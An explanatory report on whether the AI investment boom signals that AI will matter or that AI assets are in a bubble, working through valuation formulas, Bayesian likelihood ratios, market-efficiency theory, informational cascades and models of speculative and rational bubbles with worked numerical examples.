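# Are AI Investment and Hype Evidence That AI Will Matter, or Signs of a Bubble?

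## The question and the terms it needs

The AI boom is the rapid growth, since about 2023, in spending on artificial intelligence and in the market value of the companies that build and supply it. Most of the money pays for data centres, buildings full of specialised chips that train AI models and run them for customers. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect their capital spending (money for long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) to reach as much as $740 billion in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Those four companies and Oracle spent a total of $155 billion in 2022, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Both totals include some warehouses and offices that have little to do with AI, but these don't explain the increase. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van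 Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that AI investment in the United States will average 3.63% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecoms took during their American booms.

People draw opposite conclusions from these sums. Some reason that companies would not risk this much money on something trivial. In Wachter and Wachter's formal version of this argument, the companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match their spending, so the spending shows how large a gain they expect. Others think the boom feeds itself. Rising share prices attract money, which pays for more construction and brings more headlines, and both push prices up again. These sceptics took encouragement in November 2026, when the S&P 500 index of large American companies closed more than 10% below its October record (Lichtenberg, 2026, *BNP Paribas sees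 'panic selling'*).

Much of this argument conflates whether AI will matter with whether AI assets (shares, loans, data centres, stakes in private companies) cost more than they will earn. Both can be true, and a good deal of confusion comes from assuming that one rules out the other.

### What the words mean

**Importance** means a large and lasting effect of a technology on the economy or on how people live, whoever profits from it. The definition doesn't depend on who profits because competition can pass nearly all the benefit of a technology to its customers and leave little for the people who paid to build it. Air travel, for example, changed how people live, but many airlines went bankrupt.

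**Fundamental value** is what an asset's future cash payments are worth today, after discounting for time and risk. If an asset will pay $C_t$ in year $t$, for $T$ years, and investors require a yearly return of $r$ to hold something that risky, its fundamental value is

$$V_0=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{C_t}{(1+r)^t}.$$

A data centre that for five years brings in $30 million a year, after running costs, is worth about $114 million at a required return of 10%. If newer chips make it obsolete after four years, it is worth about $95 million. Nobody knows in advance which value is right, and the range of possible values is far wider for a company whose main profits are ten years away.

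A **bubble** is a price that stays above fundamental value mainly because buyers expect to resell at a higher price. *Bubbles* (Brunnermeier 2008) gives nearly the same definition, which is standard in economics. The expectation of resale distinguishes a bubble from an ordinary mistake. A pension fund that overestimates a chipmaker's profits and plans to hold the shares for thirty years has overpaid without taking part in a bubble. In this report, "overpriced" covers both cases.

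This definition is hard to apply because the price is public but the fundamental value has to be estimated. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, propose measuring the gap as the logarithm of the price minus the logarithm of the estimated fundamental value. They add that a large gap does not prove a bubble, because the estimate may have left out something real, such as a company's chance of entering a market that does not exist yet. Anyone who calls an AI share overpriced is therefore relying on a forecast of AI profits and a choice of discount rate, and a critic who rejects either one can reject the conclusion.

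In everyday use, "bubble" has a looser meaning. Barlevy (2007), in *Economic theory and asset bubbles*, distinguishes the economists' definition from the popular press's usage. *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025) describes the common usage as a rapid surge in the price of some class of asset that eventually reverses. This report calls that pattern a **boom and bust**, meaning a large price rise followed by a large fall, whether or not the price was unreasonable at the time.

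A boom and bust can happen without overpricing. Suppose a company has one experimental drug, and will be worth $1 billion if the drug works and nothing if it fails. When the chance of success is 2%, the company is worth about $20 million, ignoring discounting. Good early results raise the chance to 10% and the value to $100 million. Then the final trial fails and the shares become worthless. On a chart this looks like a mania, but every price was right given what people knew at the time. So neither a crash in AI shares nor a continued rise would by itself show whether the earlier prices were sensible.

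### Four combinations

Whether a technology is important and whether it is overpriced are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations. Each has at least one plausible historical example.

| | Assets overpriced | Assets not overpriced |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology matters** | The internet, late 1990s | The shipping container, from 1956 |
| **Technology does not matter** | Non-fungible tokens, 2021 | Quadraphonic records, 1970s |

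The internet is the usual comparison. Brunnermeier notes that an index of internet shares rose until March 2000 and had lost more than 75% of its value by the end of that year. Search, online shopping and cloud computing still became central to the economy, and Wang and Chen use the episode as their main example of how real technology and inflated prices can coexist.

The shipping container cut the cost of loading and unloading cargo so far that it reorganised world trade, without a speculative mania on anything like the internet's scale. Non-fungible tokens, which are digital records of ownership attached mostly to pictures, sold for as much as $69 million in 2021 and then lost most of their value. They fit the definition of a bubble unusually well because a picture pays its owner no cash, so a buyer could hope only to enjoy owning it or to resell it. Record companies launched quadraphonic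 records, which played through four loudspeakers instead of two, in the early 1970s and gave them up within the decade. Few people outside the hi-fi trade noticed or lost money.

These placements are judgements, and those in the right-hand column are less certain, because showing that nobody overpaid requires the same uncertain estimates as showing that somebody did. That column is also harder to fill from memory, because fairly priced technologies leave behind far fewer books and court cases than manias do. Remembered examples are therefore a poor guide to how often booms involve important technologies.

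The pricing question need not have a single answer for the whole AI industry. Wang and Chen divide the industry into layers (chips, cloud computing, data centres and power, AI models, applications, start-ups) and argue that prices can be inflated in one layer while profits support them in another. As of May 2026, they judged AI to be a real technological revolution with localised bubbles.

### How much a boom should change someone's mind

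Whether the boom is evidence that AI will matter depends on a comparison: how often do important technologies attract booms, and how often do unimportant ones? The **likelihood ratio** puts a number on this. It is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the basic theorem for updating beliefs, says how to use it:

$$\text{odds after the observation}=\text{odds before}\times\text{likelihood ratio}.$$

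Suppose someone who has heard nothing about investment gives a new technology a 20% chance of being important, and that 70% of important technologies and 20% of unimportant ones have booms. These numbers are made up to show the method. Out of 100 such technologies, 20 are important, and 14 of those have booms. The other 80 are unimportant, and 16 of those have booms. Since 14 of the 30 booms are around important technologies, news of a boom raises the chance from 20% to about 47%. In odds, this is 1 to 4 multiplied by 3.5 (70% divided by 20%), which gives 3.5 to 4.

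If booms instead accompany 50% of unimportant technologies and nothing else changes, the 80 unimportant technologies produce 40 booms rather than 16. A boom then raises the chance of importance only to about 26%, and the ratio falls to 1.4.

The difference between the two versions of the example comes entirely from how often investors get excited about technologies that go nowhere. The booms in railways, electricity and the internet support only the 70%, which is the same in both versions. A list of flops that had booms doesn't show how often flops have them, because it leaves out the flops that never had one. To measure the real frequencies, a researcher needs a list of technologies chosen without regard to whether they had booms.

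The unusual size of the AI boom might make it stronger evidence that AI will matter. If very large booms are ten times as common around important technologies as around unimportant ones, the 20% would become about 71%. Van Nieuwerburgh's comparison is weak evidence for such a ratio. Canals, railways, electrification, highways and telecoms all mattered, but the comparison covers major infrastructure programmes that the country actually built, which leaves little room for failures. There are also too few booms of this size to estimate the ratio with much confidence.

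The likelihood ratio for overpricing compares how often booms accompany overpriced assets with how often they accompany fairly priced ones. This ratio and the ratio for importance can both be high, so someone who learns of a boom can, without contradiction, become more confident both that the technology matters and that its shares are overpriced.

### Witnesses who copy one another

Thousands of investors have backed AI, and thousands of journalists have written about it. If each had judged AI independently, their agreement would be overwhelming evidence. Suppose investors who study technologies for themselves back 70% of the important ones and 20% of the unimportant ones. One such investor's backing raises the chance that a technology is important from 20% to 47%, as before. A second investor who independently backs it multiplies the odds by 3.5 again, raising the chance to about 75%.

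If the second investor copies the first, the second purchase would have happened whether or not the technology was important, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance that the technology is important stays at 47%. Most real cases lie between copying and independent judgment. An investor who copies half the time and judges independently the other half will follow the first purchase in 85% of cases if the technology is important and in 60% if it is not. That gives a ratio of about 1.4 and raises the chance to roughly 55%. When investors copy heavily, the thousandth purchase adds almost no evidence.

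Journalists and investors also influence each other. Reporters cover AI partly because share prices have moved, and some investors buy because of what they read. Heavy coverage and heavy investment are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

Few people make the largest decisions. Wachter and Wachter attribute the vast majority of AI infrastructure spending to five companies. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, AI developers get much of their computing capacity through those companies' balance sheets. Several companies' building plans may therefore depend on one developer's forecast of its own sales.

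Some purchases are poor evidence of a technology's importance even when the buyers aren't copying each other. Between 1998 and 2000, hedge funds, which were among the most sophisticated investors, held large positions in highly priced technology shares. Brunnermeier reads this as support for the idea that such investors knowingly ride bubbles, buying overpriced shares in the hope of selling before prices fall. A purchase made for that reason is evidence of what the buyer expects other buyers to do soon, but only weak evidence about the technology.

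### When direct evidence makes the signal redundant

A person in a windowless office who sees colleagues come in with wet umbrellas has good evidence of rain. Once that person goes outside and sees whether it is raining, the umbrellas add no further evidence. Philosophers say that the direct observation "screens off" the indirect one.

Investment in AI may add little evidence beyond what outsiders can already observe. Early in a technology's life, they can see little except who is investing in it. AI is past that stage. Anyone can observe which tasks it completes, how much customers pay for it, and whether firms that use it produce more per worker. If investors are responding to those same facts, an observer who has already weighed them and then treats the investment as further evidence is counting them twice.

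Suppose direct evidence alone has led someone to put the chance that AI will be important at 60%. Applying the full ratio of 3.5 would raise that to 84%. But the proper ratio compares how probable the boom is if AI will be important with how probable it is if AI won't be, *given what the person already knows*. If known facts explain most of the investment, that ratio might be only 1.2, and the chance would rise to 64%.

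How redundant the signal is depends on what investors know that outsiders don't. They surely know something, since a cloud company sees its own order book and a chipmaker sees what its customers want two years ahead. The spending also currently implies a much larger effect than direct estimates do. Wachter and Wachter calculate that, in the more moderate of their scenarios, the investment makes sense if AI adds about 5 percentage points to GDP growth in total by 2030. They contrast this with a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who started from the tasks AI could perform and arrived at a productivity gain of about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. The companies may have better information than the people who study tasks, the task studies may have fallen behind the technology, or the companies may be too optimistic. The boom adds to the case for AI's importance only to the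 extent that one of the first two explanations is right.

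## Why investment could reveal future value

Economists have good reasons to think that prices reflect some, but never all, of investors' private knowledge.

### Prices as summaries of scattered knowledge

Hayek (1945) pointed out in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that nobody holds all the knowledge an economy runs on. One person knows about a half-empty cargo ship, and another knows about an idle machine. In his main example, someone finds a new use for tin, or a source of supply disappears. The few people who know about it bid for the remaining tin, and the price rises. Everyone else who uses tin then economises, though most never learn why the price rose.

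AI investment could work the same way. When customers want more computing power than a cloud company can supply, the company orders more chips. The orders raise the chipmaker's sales and then its share price. An investor who has never seen the cloud company's order book can infer something about its customers' demand from that price.

Hayek thought it significant that tin users don't need to know why tin is scarce, but anyone using share prices to judge whether AI will matter needs to know why those prices rose. AI shares can rise because investors expect larger profits, will accept a lower return, or hope to resell at a higher price. Only the expected profits are relevant to AI's importance, and we can't tell from the price alone how much of the rise they explain.

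Fama (1970) applied the idea to shares and bonds in *Efficient Capital Markets*. He called a market "efficient" if its prices always fully reflect all available information. Competition is supposed to make this happen. If traders learn that a $50 share is really worth $60, they buy it until it costs $60, as Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama Efficient Markets and the Nobel Prize* explains. An efficient price, like the drug company's share price before its final trial, can still turn out to have been far too high. If the market for AI shares is efficient in this sense, an outsider who thinks they are too expensive is probably missing something.

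### Why prices can't reflect everything

Research costs money, and Grossman and Stiglitz proved in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices cannot fully reflect information that is costly to gather.

Suppose a fund would have to spend $1 million to find out how much companies plan to spend on AI next year. If share prices already reflected that information, neither this fund nor any other would gain by paying for it, so nobody would do the research. But then prices couldn't reflect the information, and the first fund to pay for it could make a large profit.

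The outcome in Grossman and Stiglitz's model lies between these extremes. Some traders pay for information, and the rest try to infer it from the price. The supply of shares varies at random, so a high price might mean that informed traders have good news or only that few shares are for sale. Because of this noise, the uninformed can't work out everything the informed know, and the informed earn enough to cover their research. More traders become informed until the gain from research no longer exceeds its cost.

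Fama came to treat full efficiency as a benchmark. In *Efficient Capital Markets: II* (1991), he noted that the strong version of his hypothesis requires information and trading to cost nothing. He thought a weaker version was more sensible, in which prices reflect information up to the point where acting on it stops being profitable.

AI share prices probably contain some knowledge that an outsider would have to pay a lot to get. How much they contain depends on how many investors did their own research, which you can't tell from the price. Capital spending can be more direct evidence, because a cloud company that builds a data centre is acting on its own order book.

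### Testing whether a price is right

Checking how well prices reflect information is hard because it requires a standard for what the price should have been. As Fama says in Walker's interview *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, "You need a model that tells you how prices get formed." A test for mispricing therefore tests both the market and the model, which Fama calls the joint hypothesis problem.

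Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide Over Market Efficiency* uses the capital asset pricing model to show why it is hard to test whether market prices are right. In that model, a share's expected return depends only on its beta, a measure of how strongly the share moves with the whole market. Researchers have found returns that the model doesn't explain, but those returns alone don't show whether the market makes mistakes or investors care about risks that beta leaves out.

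The same difficulty arises with a single AI share. If a company's dividend grows at a constant rate forever, the formula for fundamental value simplifies to

$$P=\frac{D}{r-g},$$

where $D$ is next year's dividend, $r$ is the yearly return that investors require and $g$ is the growth rate. Suppose a company will pay $4 next year, and everyone agrees that the dividend will then grow by 5% a year. The share is worth $80 if investors require 10% and $100 if they require 9%. When it trades at $100, a critic who uses 10% will call it 25% overpriced and a defender who uses 9% will call it fair. They agree about everything the company will ever do and disagree by one percentage point about a number that neither can observe.

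Because of this problem, Wang and Chen ask for several kinds of evidence before calling any part of the AI industry a bubble. People who think the market is right face the same problem, since they can't test that belief without a model either. But some models are more believable than others. People who defend a price can state the growth and required return that would justify it, and others can judge whether those numbers are reasonable.

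### Why uncertainty can raise a price

Uncertainty about growth can justify a high share price. Suppose investors require a 10% annual return and think a company's dividend is equally likely to grow by 2% or 8% a year. The share is worth 12.5 times the dividend if it grows by 2% and 50 times if it grows by 8%, for an average of 31.25. If the dividend were certain to grow by 5%, the average of the two rates, the share would be worth only 20 times the dividend. The uncertain company is worth more because fast growth adds far more value than slow growth takes away.

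An analyst who puts an average growth forecast into the formula will therefore undervalue a company with uncertain prospects. *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2004; final version 2006) argues that critics of internet shares made this mistake.

Pástor and Veronesi tested the idea on the Nasdaq, the American exchange where most technology companies traded, at its peak on 10 March 2000. Its companies were then worth 8.55 times their book value, the accounting value of what shareholders own. Pástor and Veronesi assumed that these companies would earn 3 percentage points a year more on their book value than older companies did, and that competition would end this advantage after an expected 20 years. They also assumed that investors required 3 points a year more from shares in general than from safe bonds. Under these assumptions, the Nasdaq should have traded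 at 4.87 times book value if investors had been certain of the companies' average future profitability. A ratio of 8.55 requires uncertainty about that profitability of about 3.4 percentage points either way (one standard deviation).

Pástor and Veronesi then checked whether that much uncertainty was believable. In their model, greater uncertainty also makes prices swing more, and 3.4 points implies yearly volatility of about 47%. The Nasdaq's actual volatility was between 41% and 47%, whereas the model gives only about 25% with no uncertainty. Yahoo's shares traded at 78 times book value, which they calculated implied a 1 in 152 chance that it would match Microsoft's profitability of the previous twelve years, so the price did not require an unreasonable belief. Amazon's price was harder to justify because it required average profitability 10 points above that of older companies, at a time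 when Amazon was losing more than its entire book value each year.

The model can also account for the crash. Nasdaq companies' profitability fell from 9% in 1999 to −3% in 2000, and investors who had been very unsure about the long run would have cut their forecasts sharply.

This shows that the prices could have been reasonable. Pástor and Veronesi claim no more than that, and they accept that some investors behaved irrationally. The volatility check is also weaker than it looks, because speculation can make prices swing too. And the result depends on how long fast growth can last. Suppose the dividend in the earlier example grows by 2% or 8% a year for only twenty years, and by 3% a year after that. The uncertain company is then worth 18.9 times its dividend and the certain one 17.6, so the premium for uncertainty shrinks from 56% to 7%. A good deal of the value of Pástor and Veronesi's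 companies comes from the chance that they will stay ahead for much longer than twenty years.

Uncertainty also makes a high price harder to interpret. A share worth 20 times its dividend might belong to a company that is certain to grow by 5% a year, or to one with a 20% chance of growing by 8% and an 80% chance of growing by 2%. So investors who believe AI will probably disappoint can still pay high prices for AI shares if they think success would be profitable enough. The boom is therefore better evidence that AI could be enormously profitable than that it probably will be.

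Small changes in investors' expectations about growth can move share prices a lot. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) gives the example of a share whose $1 dividend will grow by either 1% or 9% a year. If the chance of fast growth drops from 50% to 40%, the share's value drops from $55.56 to $46.67.

### How a successful technology can produce a crash

All these examples hold the required return fixed while growth becomes more uncertain. That makes sense for a small company, because an investor with shares in hundreds of companies barely notices if one fails, but less sense for a technology that the whole economy is about to depend on. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) presents a second model built around this difference, in which a successful technology typically produces a boom and bust even though every investor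 is rational.

In the model, a new technology might make the economy more or less productive. Adopting it everywhere at once would be too risky, so a few small companies try it first while others wait to see the results. Their shares are risky, but investors can spread that risk across many holdings, so they don't ask for much extra return. If the early results are good, expected profits rise and so do the share prices.

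Good results also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. Once that looks probable, everyone's wealth depends on how well it works, and nobody can avoid the risk by owning other shares. Investors demand a higher return for bearing that risk, which pushes prices down. At first the better profits more than offset this, so the pioneers' shares rise. As adoption nears, the higher required return has the larger effect, and their shares fall while the news about the technology is still good.

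Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. They use the same company as before, with dividend growth of 2% or 8%.

| Stage | Chance of fast growth | Required return | Price per $1 of dividend |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early experiments | 10% | 10% | $16.25 |
| Promising results | 50% | 10% | $31.25 |
| Adoption close | 80% | 13% | $17.82 |

The company's prospects improve at every stage, but its share price falls 43% between the last two stages. In the full model, investors allow in advance for the chance that the required return will rise.

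Investors who allow for this still don't sell before the fall because they don't know they are living through a technological revolution. Pástor and Veronesi ran 50,000 simulations, and the economy adopted the technology in only about 2% of them. Across all the runs, investors earned on average exactly the return they expected. The rise and fall appears when a researcher picks out the successes afterwards. In a version of the model timed to fit the internet, the pioneers' market value rose fivefold on average and then halved. In the runs without adoption, share prices mostly drifted down a little relative to book value.

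The history of the internet fits parts of the model well. Between 1997 and 2002 the Nasdaq's beta, measured against shares on the older American exchanges, rose from 1.0 to 2.0, so its risk was becoming harder to avoid by owning other shares. Pástor and Veronesi found a similar pattern in American railways, whose shares fell 58% between June 1853 and October 1857 while other shares fell 34%. They argue that theories based on irrational investors don't usually predict a rising beta.

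Their evidence is partly circular, though. In the model, beta peaks at adoption, and Pástor and Veronesi use that peak to help date the internet's adoption to 2002. They also cite the rise in productivity growth afterwards, but a figure they quote shows that American labour productivity had already sped up in 1995. The railway estimates also rest on few companies and noisy prices. Two cases, both chosen because the technology succeeded, can't show how much of a typical crash comes from changing risk and how much from earlier folly.

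For AI, the more serious gap is that the model doesn't explain investment. Its pioneers use a negligible amount of capital, so they can't overbuild. Pástor and Veronesi acknowledge that companies clearly overbuilt internet infrastructure in the 1990s, and that irrationality may have contributed. So their model can justify high prices for AI shares, but not the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies are spending on data centres.

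FARFE, a foundation of finance scholars, honoured the 2009 paper with a prize. Its *Press Release Announcing the Ninth Ross Prize* suggests that the same pattern may be emerging in AI shares. Advisor Perspectives concludes that AI companies' valuations will fall relative to their earnings as AI's economic significance becomes clearer. Either falling prices or rising earnings could cause this. If the model is right, AI's success could even cause a crash in AI shares.

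### Profit is a small part of importance

Even perfectly informed investors forecast only the profits from a technology, and customers may get most of the benefit. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations. Profits would rise with productivity if innovators kept the gains, but competition could pass those gains on to customers through lower prices. Nordhaus modeled the profits that innovation brings above a normal return on capital, and fitted the model to data on American nonfarm business from 1948 to 2001.

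The figure is so low because innovators start with a small share of the benefits and soon lose most of it. Nordhaus put the initial share at about 7% and assumed it shrinks by about 20% a year as rivals catch up. If an innovation benefits society by $100 a year forever, those benefits are worth $1,111 today at a discount rate of 9%. The innovator gets $7 in the first year and 20% less each year after that, which is worth $24 today, or 2.2% of the total.

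The 2.2% figure is an average over every kind of innovation, and AI may be different. A company that controls something scarce, such as the best chips, can keep much more than 2.2% of the value it creates while it has no close rival. A company can also profit without creating much value, for example by using AI to win customers from a competitor whose product was just as good. So multiplying AI profits by a fixed number isn't a reliable way to estimate how important AI is.

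Still, if AI is like the average innovation, its backers' profits will greatly understate its importance. At Nordhaus's rate, every $1 billion of profit above a normal return corresponds to about $45 billion of total benefit. If investors are right to expect large profits above a normal return from AI, the benefit to everyone else should be far larger. Disappointing profits would be only weak evidence that AI doesn't matter.

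By the same arithmetic, an innovation worth $10 trillion to society would bring its innovators extra profits worth only about $220 billion. Investors who judged its value to society correctly but expected innovators to keep 10% of it would value those profits at $1 trillion, more than four times too much. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of Nordhaus's study, suggests that this kind of mistake may have caused part of the internet bubble.

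## How a boom can feed on itself

A boom can also grow without anyone learning anything new about the technology. For example, investors may copy earlier investors or buy shares just to resell them. Each explanation requires particular conditions, some of which fit share prices better and some data centres.

### When copying is sensible

Two 1992 papers, Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, independently showed that rational people can copy one another and ignore what they know themselves. The second paper called this an **informational cascade**.

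Suppose companies decide one after another whether to invest in a technology that is equally likely to succeed or fail. Each does its own research, which gives the right answer two times in three. Each can see whether earlier companies invested, but not what their research found.

The first company invests if its research is favourable. The second can work out what the first one found. If both findings are favourable, it invests too. If they conflict, they cancel out and the chance of success is back to 50%. We assume that a company in this position follows its own research.

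If the first two companies both invest, the third infers that both had favourable findings, which put the odds of success at 4 to 1. If its own research is unfavourable, the odds only fall to 2 to 1, so it invests either way. The fourth company therefore learns nothing from the third's decision and faces the same choice, as does every company after it.

The first two findings are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise they disagree, and the third company starts afresh. One cascade in five is therefore wrong, and the formula in Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues' *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) gives the same figure. In the 1992 version of the model, undecided companies toss a coin, which raises the figure to two in seven. Both error rates are lower than the one in three for a company relying only on its own research, so copying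 makes sense for each company. But if 101 companies pooled their research and followed the majority of the findings, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

From an outsider's perspective, a cascade of investment is four times as likely if the technology will succeed as if it will fail, whether three companies have invested or three thousand.

Cascades are also fragile, because a single public report can break them up. Suppose a thousand companies have invested, but their agreement rests on the research of only two, which gives odds of success of 4:1. An unfavourable public report that is as reliable as one company's research then lowers the odds to 2:1. The next company with unfavourable research now puts the chance of success at 50%, follows its own findings and stays out.

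In the model, investing costs the same however many others have already done it, which isn't true of buying shares. If a share is worth $1 after success and nothing after failure, two purchases by informed investors should raise its price from 50 cents to 80 cents. A third investor with unfavourable research would value the share at 67 cents and decline to buy, which would reveal that the research was unfavourable. The cost of a data centre doesn't automatically rise when opinions of AI improve, so cascades explain building better than they explain share prices.

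Even for building, the simple model probably exaggerates how easily cascades form. In the model, companies either invest or don't, whereas a real cloud company chooses how many billions to spend. According to the 2021 review, such finely graded choices usually reveal what people privately know, which keeps cascades from forming. One exception is Banerjee's model, in which people choose from a continuous range of options but only one pays anything, so early choosers can still lead everyone to a wrong one.

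*Herding Through Booms and Busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) puts rational copying into a model of the whole economy. In this model, booms and busts arise when a new technology is unproductive but investors' early information about it was too optimistic. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, by contrast, the typical boom and bust accompanies a technology that succeeds. An observer can't tell which account is right from a rise and fall in investment or prices alone.

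### Buying to resell

An investor who plans to resell cares mainly about what the next buyer will pay. Suppose a share's price exceeds its fundamental value by $B_t$. This excess pays no cash, so a rational investor will pay for it only if it is expected to grow at the required return $r$:

$$E_t[B_{t+1}]=(1+r)B_t.$$

Economists call this a rational bubble. In Blanchard and Watson's version, which Xiong describes in *Bubbles, Crises, and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (2013), the bubble has a constant chance $q$ of bursting in each period. While it lasts, it has to grow fast enough to make up for that risk, at a rate $g$ given by

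$$1+g=\frac{1+r}{1-q}.$$

If investors require a 10% annual return and a bubble has a 20% chance of bursting each year, the bubble must grow by 37.5% a year until it bursts. A bubble that survives ten years will be about 24 times its original size, though only 11% survive that long. Investors can all know this and still be willing to buy.

A rational bubble needs an asset with no final date and a price with no upper limit. In an AI chip's last useful year, nobody would pay more than its use is worth, because no later buyer would want it. Knowing this, nobody would overpay the year before either, and so on back to the present. That argument doesn't rule out a bubble in the chipmaker's shares, which have no final date. But Tirole argued in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations* (1982) that price bubbles depend on short-sighted traders. He found that unless traders start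 with different beliefs or use the market as insurance, speculation requires them to have plans that are inconsistent with one another.

In 1978, Harrison and Kreps had already analyzed markets where traders do have different beliefs. Xiong illustrates their idea with an asset that pays $100 after two pieces of good news, $50 after one piece of each, and nothing after two pieces of bad news. Investor A always thinks good news has a 50% chance. Investor B starts with the same view but overreacts, raising the chance to 80% after good news and cutting it to 20% after bad. The interest rate is zero.

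| | A's estimate of value | B's estimate of value | Price |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At the start | $50 | $50 | $57.50 |
| After good news | $75 | $90 | $90 |
| After bad news | $25 | $10 | $25 |

At the start, both investors think the asset is worth $50, but each would pay $57.50 for it. A expects to sell to B at $90 after good news, and B expects to sell to A at $25 after bad news. The extra $7.50 is the value of being able to resell to the other investor when the other is more optimistic.

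This requires opinions that change over time and some obstacle to **short selling**, which means borrowing an asset and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less. If A could freely sell short after good news, those sales would hold the price below $90.

Xiong's account of Palm, which made pocket computers, shows how overpricing can last when shares are hard to sell short. In early 2000 Palm's owner, 3Com, sold 5% of the company to the public and announced that it would give the rest to 3Com shareholders. At the market price, the remaining 95% was worth $23 billion more than the whole of 3Com. Most claims of overpricing depend on a forecast of profits, but this one required only comparing the two companies' market values. Traders who noticed the mismatch had trouble borrowing Palm shares to sell short. It disappeared over the following months as short selling increased.

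Scheinkman and Xiong's *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles* (2002) explains why one group of investors might be more optimistic at one time and another group later. In its model, two groups see the same information, but each trusts a different part of it too much. Every buyer gains the chance to resell to the other group if that group becomes more optimistic, and so does the next buyer, so even small disagreements can add a lot to the price. The bubble is larger when investors are more overconfident or when the asset's fundamentals are more volatile, both of which are plausible for a new technology.

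Their model also produces very heavy trading, which helps distinguish it from the argument that uncertain growth justifies a high price. Investors who agree about an uncertain company have little reason to trade its shares. According to Xiong, internet companies made up about 6% of the American stock market's value at the peak of the internet boom, but 20% of its trading. That fits the resale theory. But investors also trade when important news arrives, so heavy trading alone doesn't prove a bubble.

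### Why informed traders may not correct prices

Professional traders who think a share is overpriced could sell it short until the price falls. But most of them manage other people's money, and Shleifer and Vishny showed in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997) how this can stop them from short selling just when shares are most overpriced.

Suppose a fund with $100 million sells short $100 million of a stock that trades at $150 a share but is worth $100. The price then rises to $180, and the fund loses $20 million. The trade is now more attractive, because the price has further to fall. But the clients see only the loss and can't tell whether the manager was unlucky or incompetent, so they withdraw $20 million. With $60 million left, the fund may have to buy back some of the shares, which pushes the price up further. A manager who foresees this will start with a smaller bet.

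*The limits of the limits of arbitrage* (Brav, Heaton and Li, 2010) tested whether mispricing is worse among shares whose prices move unpredictably, which are riskier to bet against. It found strong support for this among overpriced shares and none among underpriced ones. If the same pattern holds for AI shares, professional traders are less likely to correct prices that are too high than prices that are too low.

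Even traders with secure funding may prefer to wait. In a 2003 model by Abreu and Brunnermeier, which Xiong also describes, irrational buyers push up a price while rational traders discover the bubble at different times. No trader can burst it alone, and none knows how many others have noticed. Suppose a share rises by 3% in any month when the bubble survives and falls by 40% when it bursts. A trader who sees a 5% chance of a burst this month expects to gain 0.85% by holding on. At a 10% chance, the trader expects to lose 1.3% and sells. A minor news story can cause a crash if it leads everyone to sell at the same time.

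These theories explain how overpricing lasts, but not why it begins. They also imply that a lack of heavy short selling is poor evidence that AI shares are fairly priced.

### Fear of falling behind

Managers may copy one another even if they don't think the others know anything. In a 1990 model by the economists Scharfstein and Stein, as Bikhchandani and colleagues summarise it, a manager may imitate an earlier one to seem able. In the model, good managers tend to reach the same conclusion because they are all responding to the truth, while bad managers' conclusions are more random. A manager who disagrees with the others therefore looks less able.

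Suppose an executive thinks a large AI project has only a 40% chance of paying off. If the executive joins rivals in building and the project fails, the board will blame the whole industry, and the executive has a 10% chance of being fired. If the executive refuses and the rivals succeed, that chance is 60%. In the other two cases, the job is safe. Building therefore carries a 6% risk of being fired and refusing a 24% risk, so the executive builds. Outsiders who take the project as a sign of confidence in AI will be wrong, because the executive is building to protect their job and thinks the project will probably fail.

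This depends on boards judging executives against their rivals. A founder who controls the company has less reason to worry about being fired. Executives whose pay depends mainly on whether the project makes money would also have less reason to copy rivals.

Investors can fear falling behind even when nobody is judging them. *Technological innovation and real investment booms and busts* (DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer, 2007) presents a model in which rational, cautious people put too much money into a risky technology because they will later compete with their neighbours for the same goods. Sometimes they invest so much that they should expect to lose money.

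Housing is a simple example of how investing with the neighbours works as insurance. If a technology succeeds and makes the neighbours rich, they will bid up local rents, and someone who didn't invest may struggle to afford a home. If it fails, everyone who invested is poorer, but rents fall, so they can still afford an ordinary home. Someone who stayed out could then afford a much better one, but a cautious person may care more about avoiding a very bad home if the technology succeeds.

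In this model, overinvestment increases with the technology's risk, even though risk normally deters cautious investors. *Relative wealth concerns and financial bubbles*, a companion paper by the same economists, found that such investors also herd into risky securities and drive down those securities' expected returns.

The model is about people and what they can buy, but something similar may apply to a technology company that fears losing its whole business to a rival with better AI. Such a company could spend heavily without expecting the investment to make a profit on average. Its spending would still be some evidence that its managers think AI might transform their market, since they would have no reason to insure against something they thought impossible.

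### Prices that change beliefs, and prices that change companies

In the economist Robert Shiller's account of bubbles, a price rise makes investors more confident, so they buy more and the price rises again. Stories help spread this confidence. People hear that a neighbour has made money and find reasons to think the gains will continue, and journalists report the gains and the reasons.

The strength of the feedback makes a great difference. Suppose good news raises a share price by $1, and every $1 rise attracts buying that adds another 60 cents. The total rise is

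$$1+0.6+0.6^2+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-0.6}=\$2.50.$$

If each dollar attracts another 90 cents, an initial dollar leads to a total of $10. Once buyers expect prices to keep rising, they can be disappointed when prices merely level off, which can start the process in reverse.

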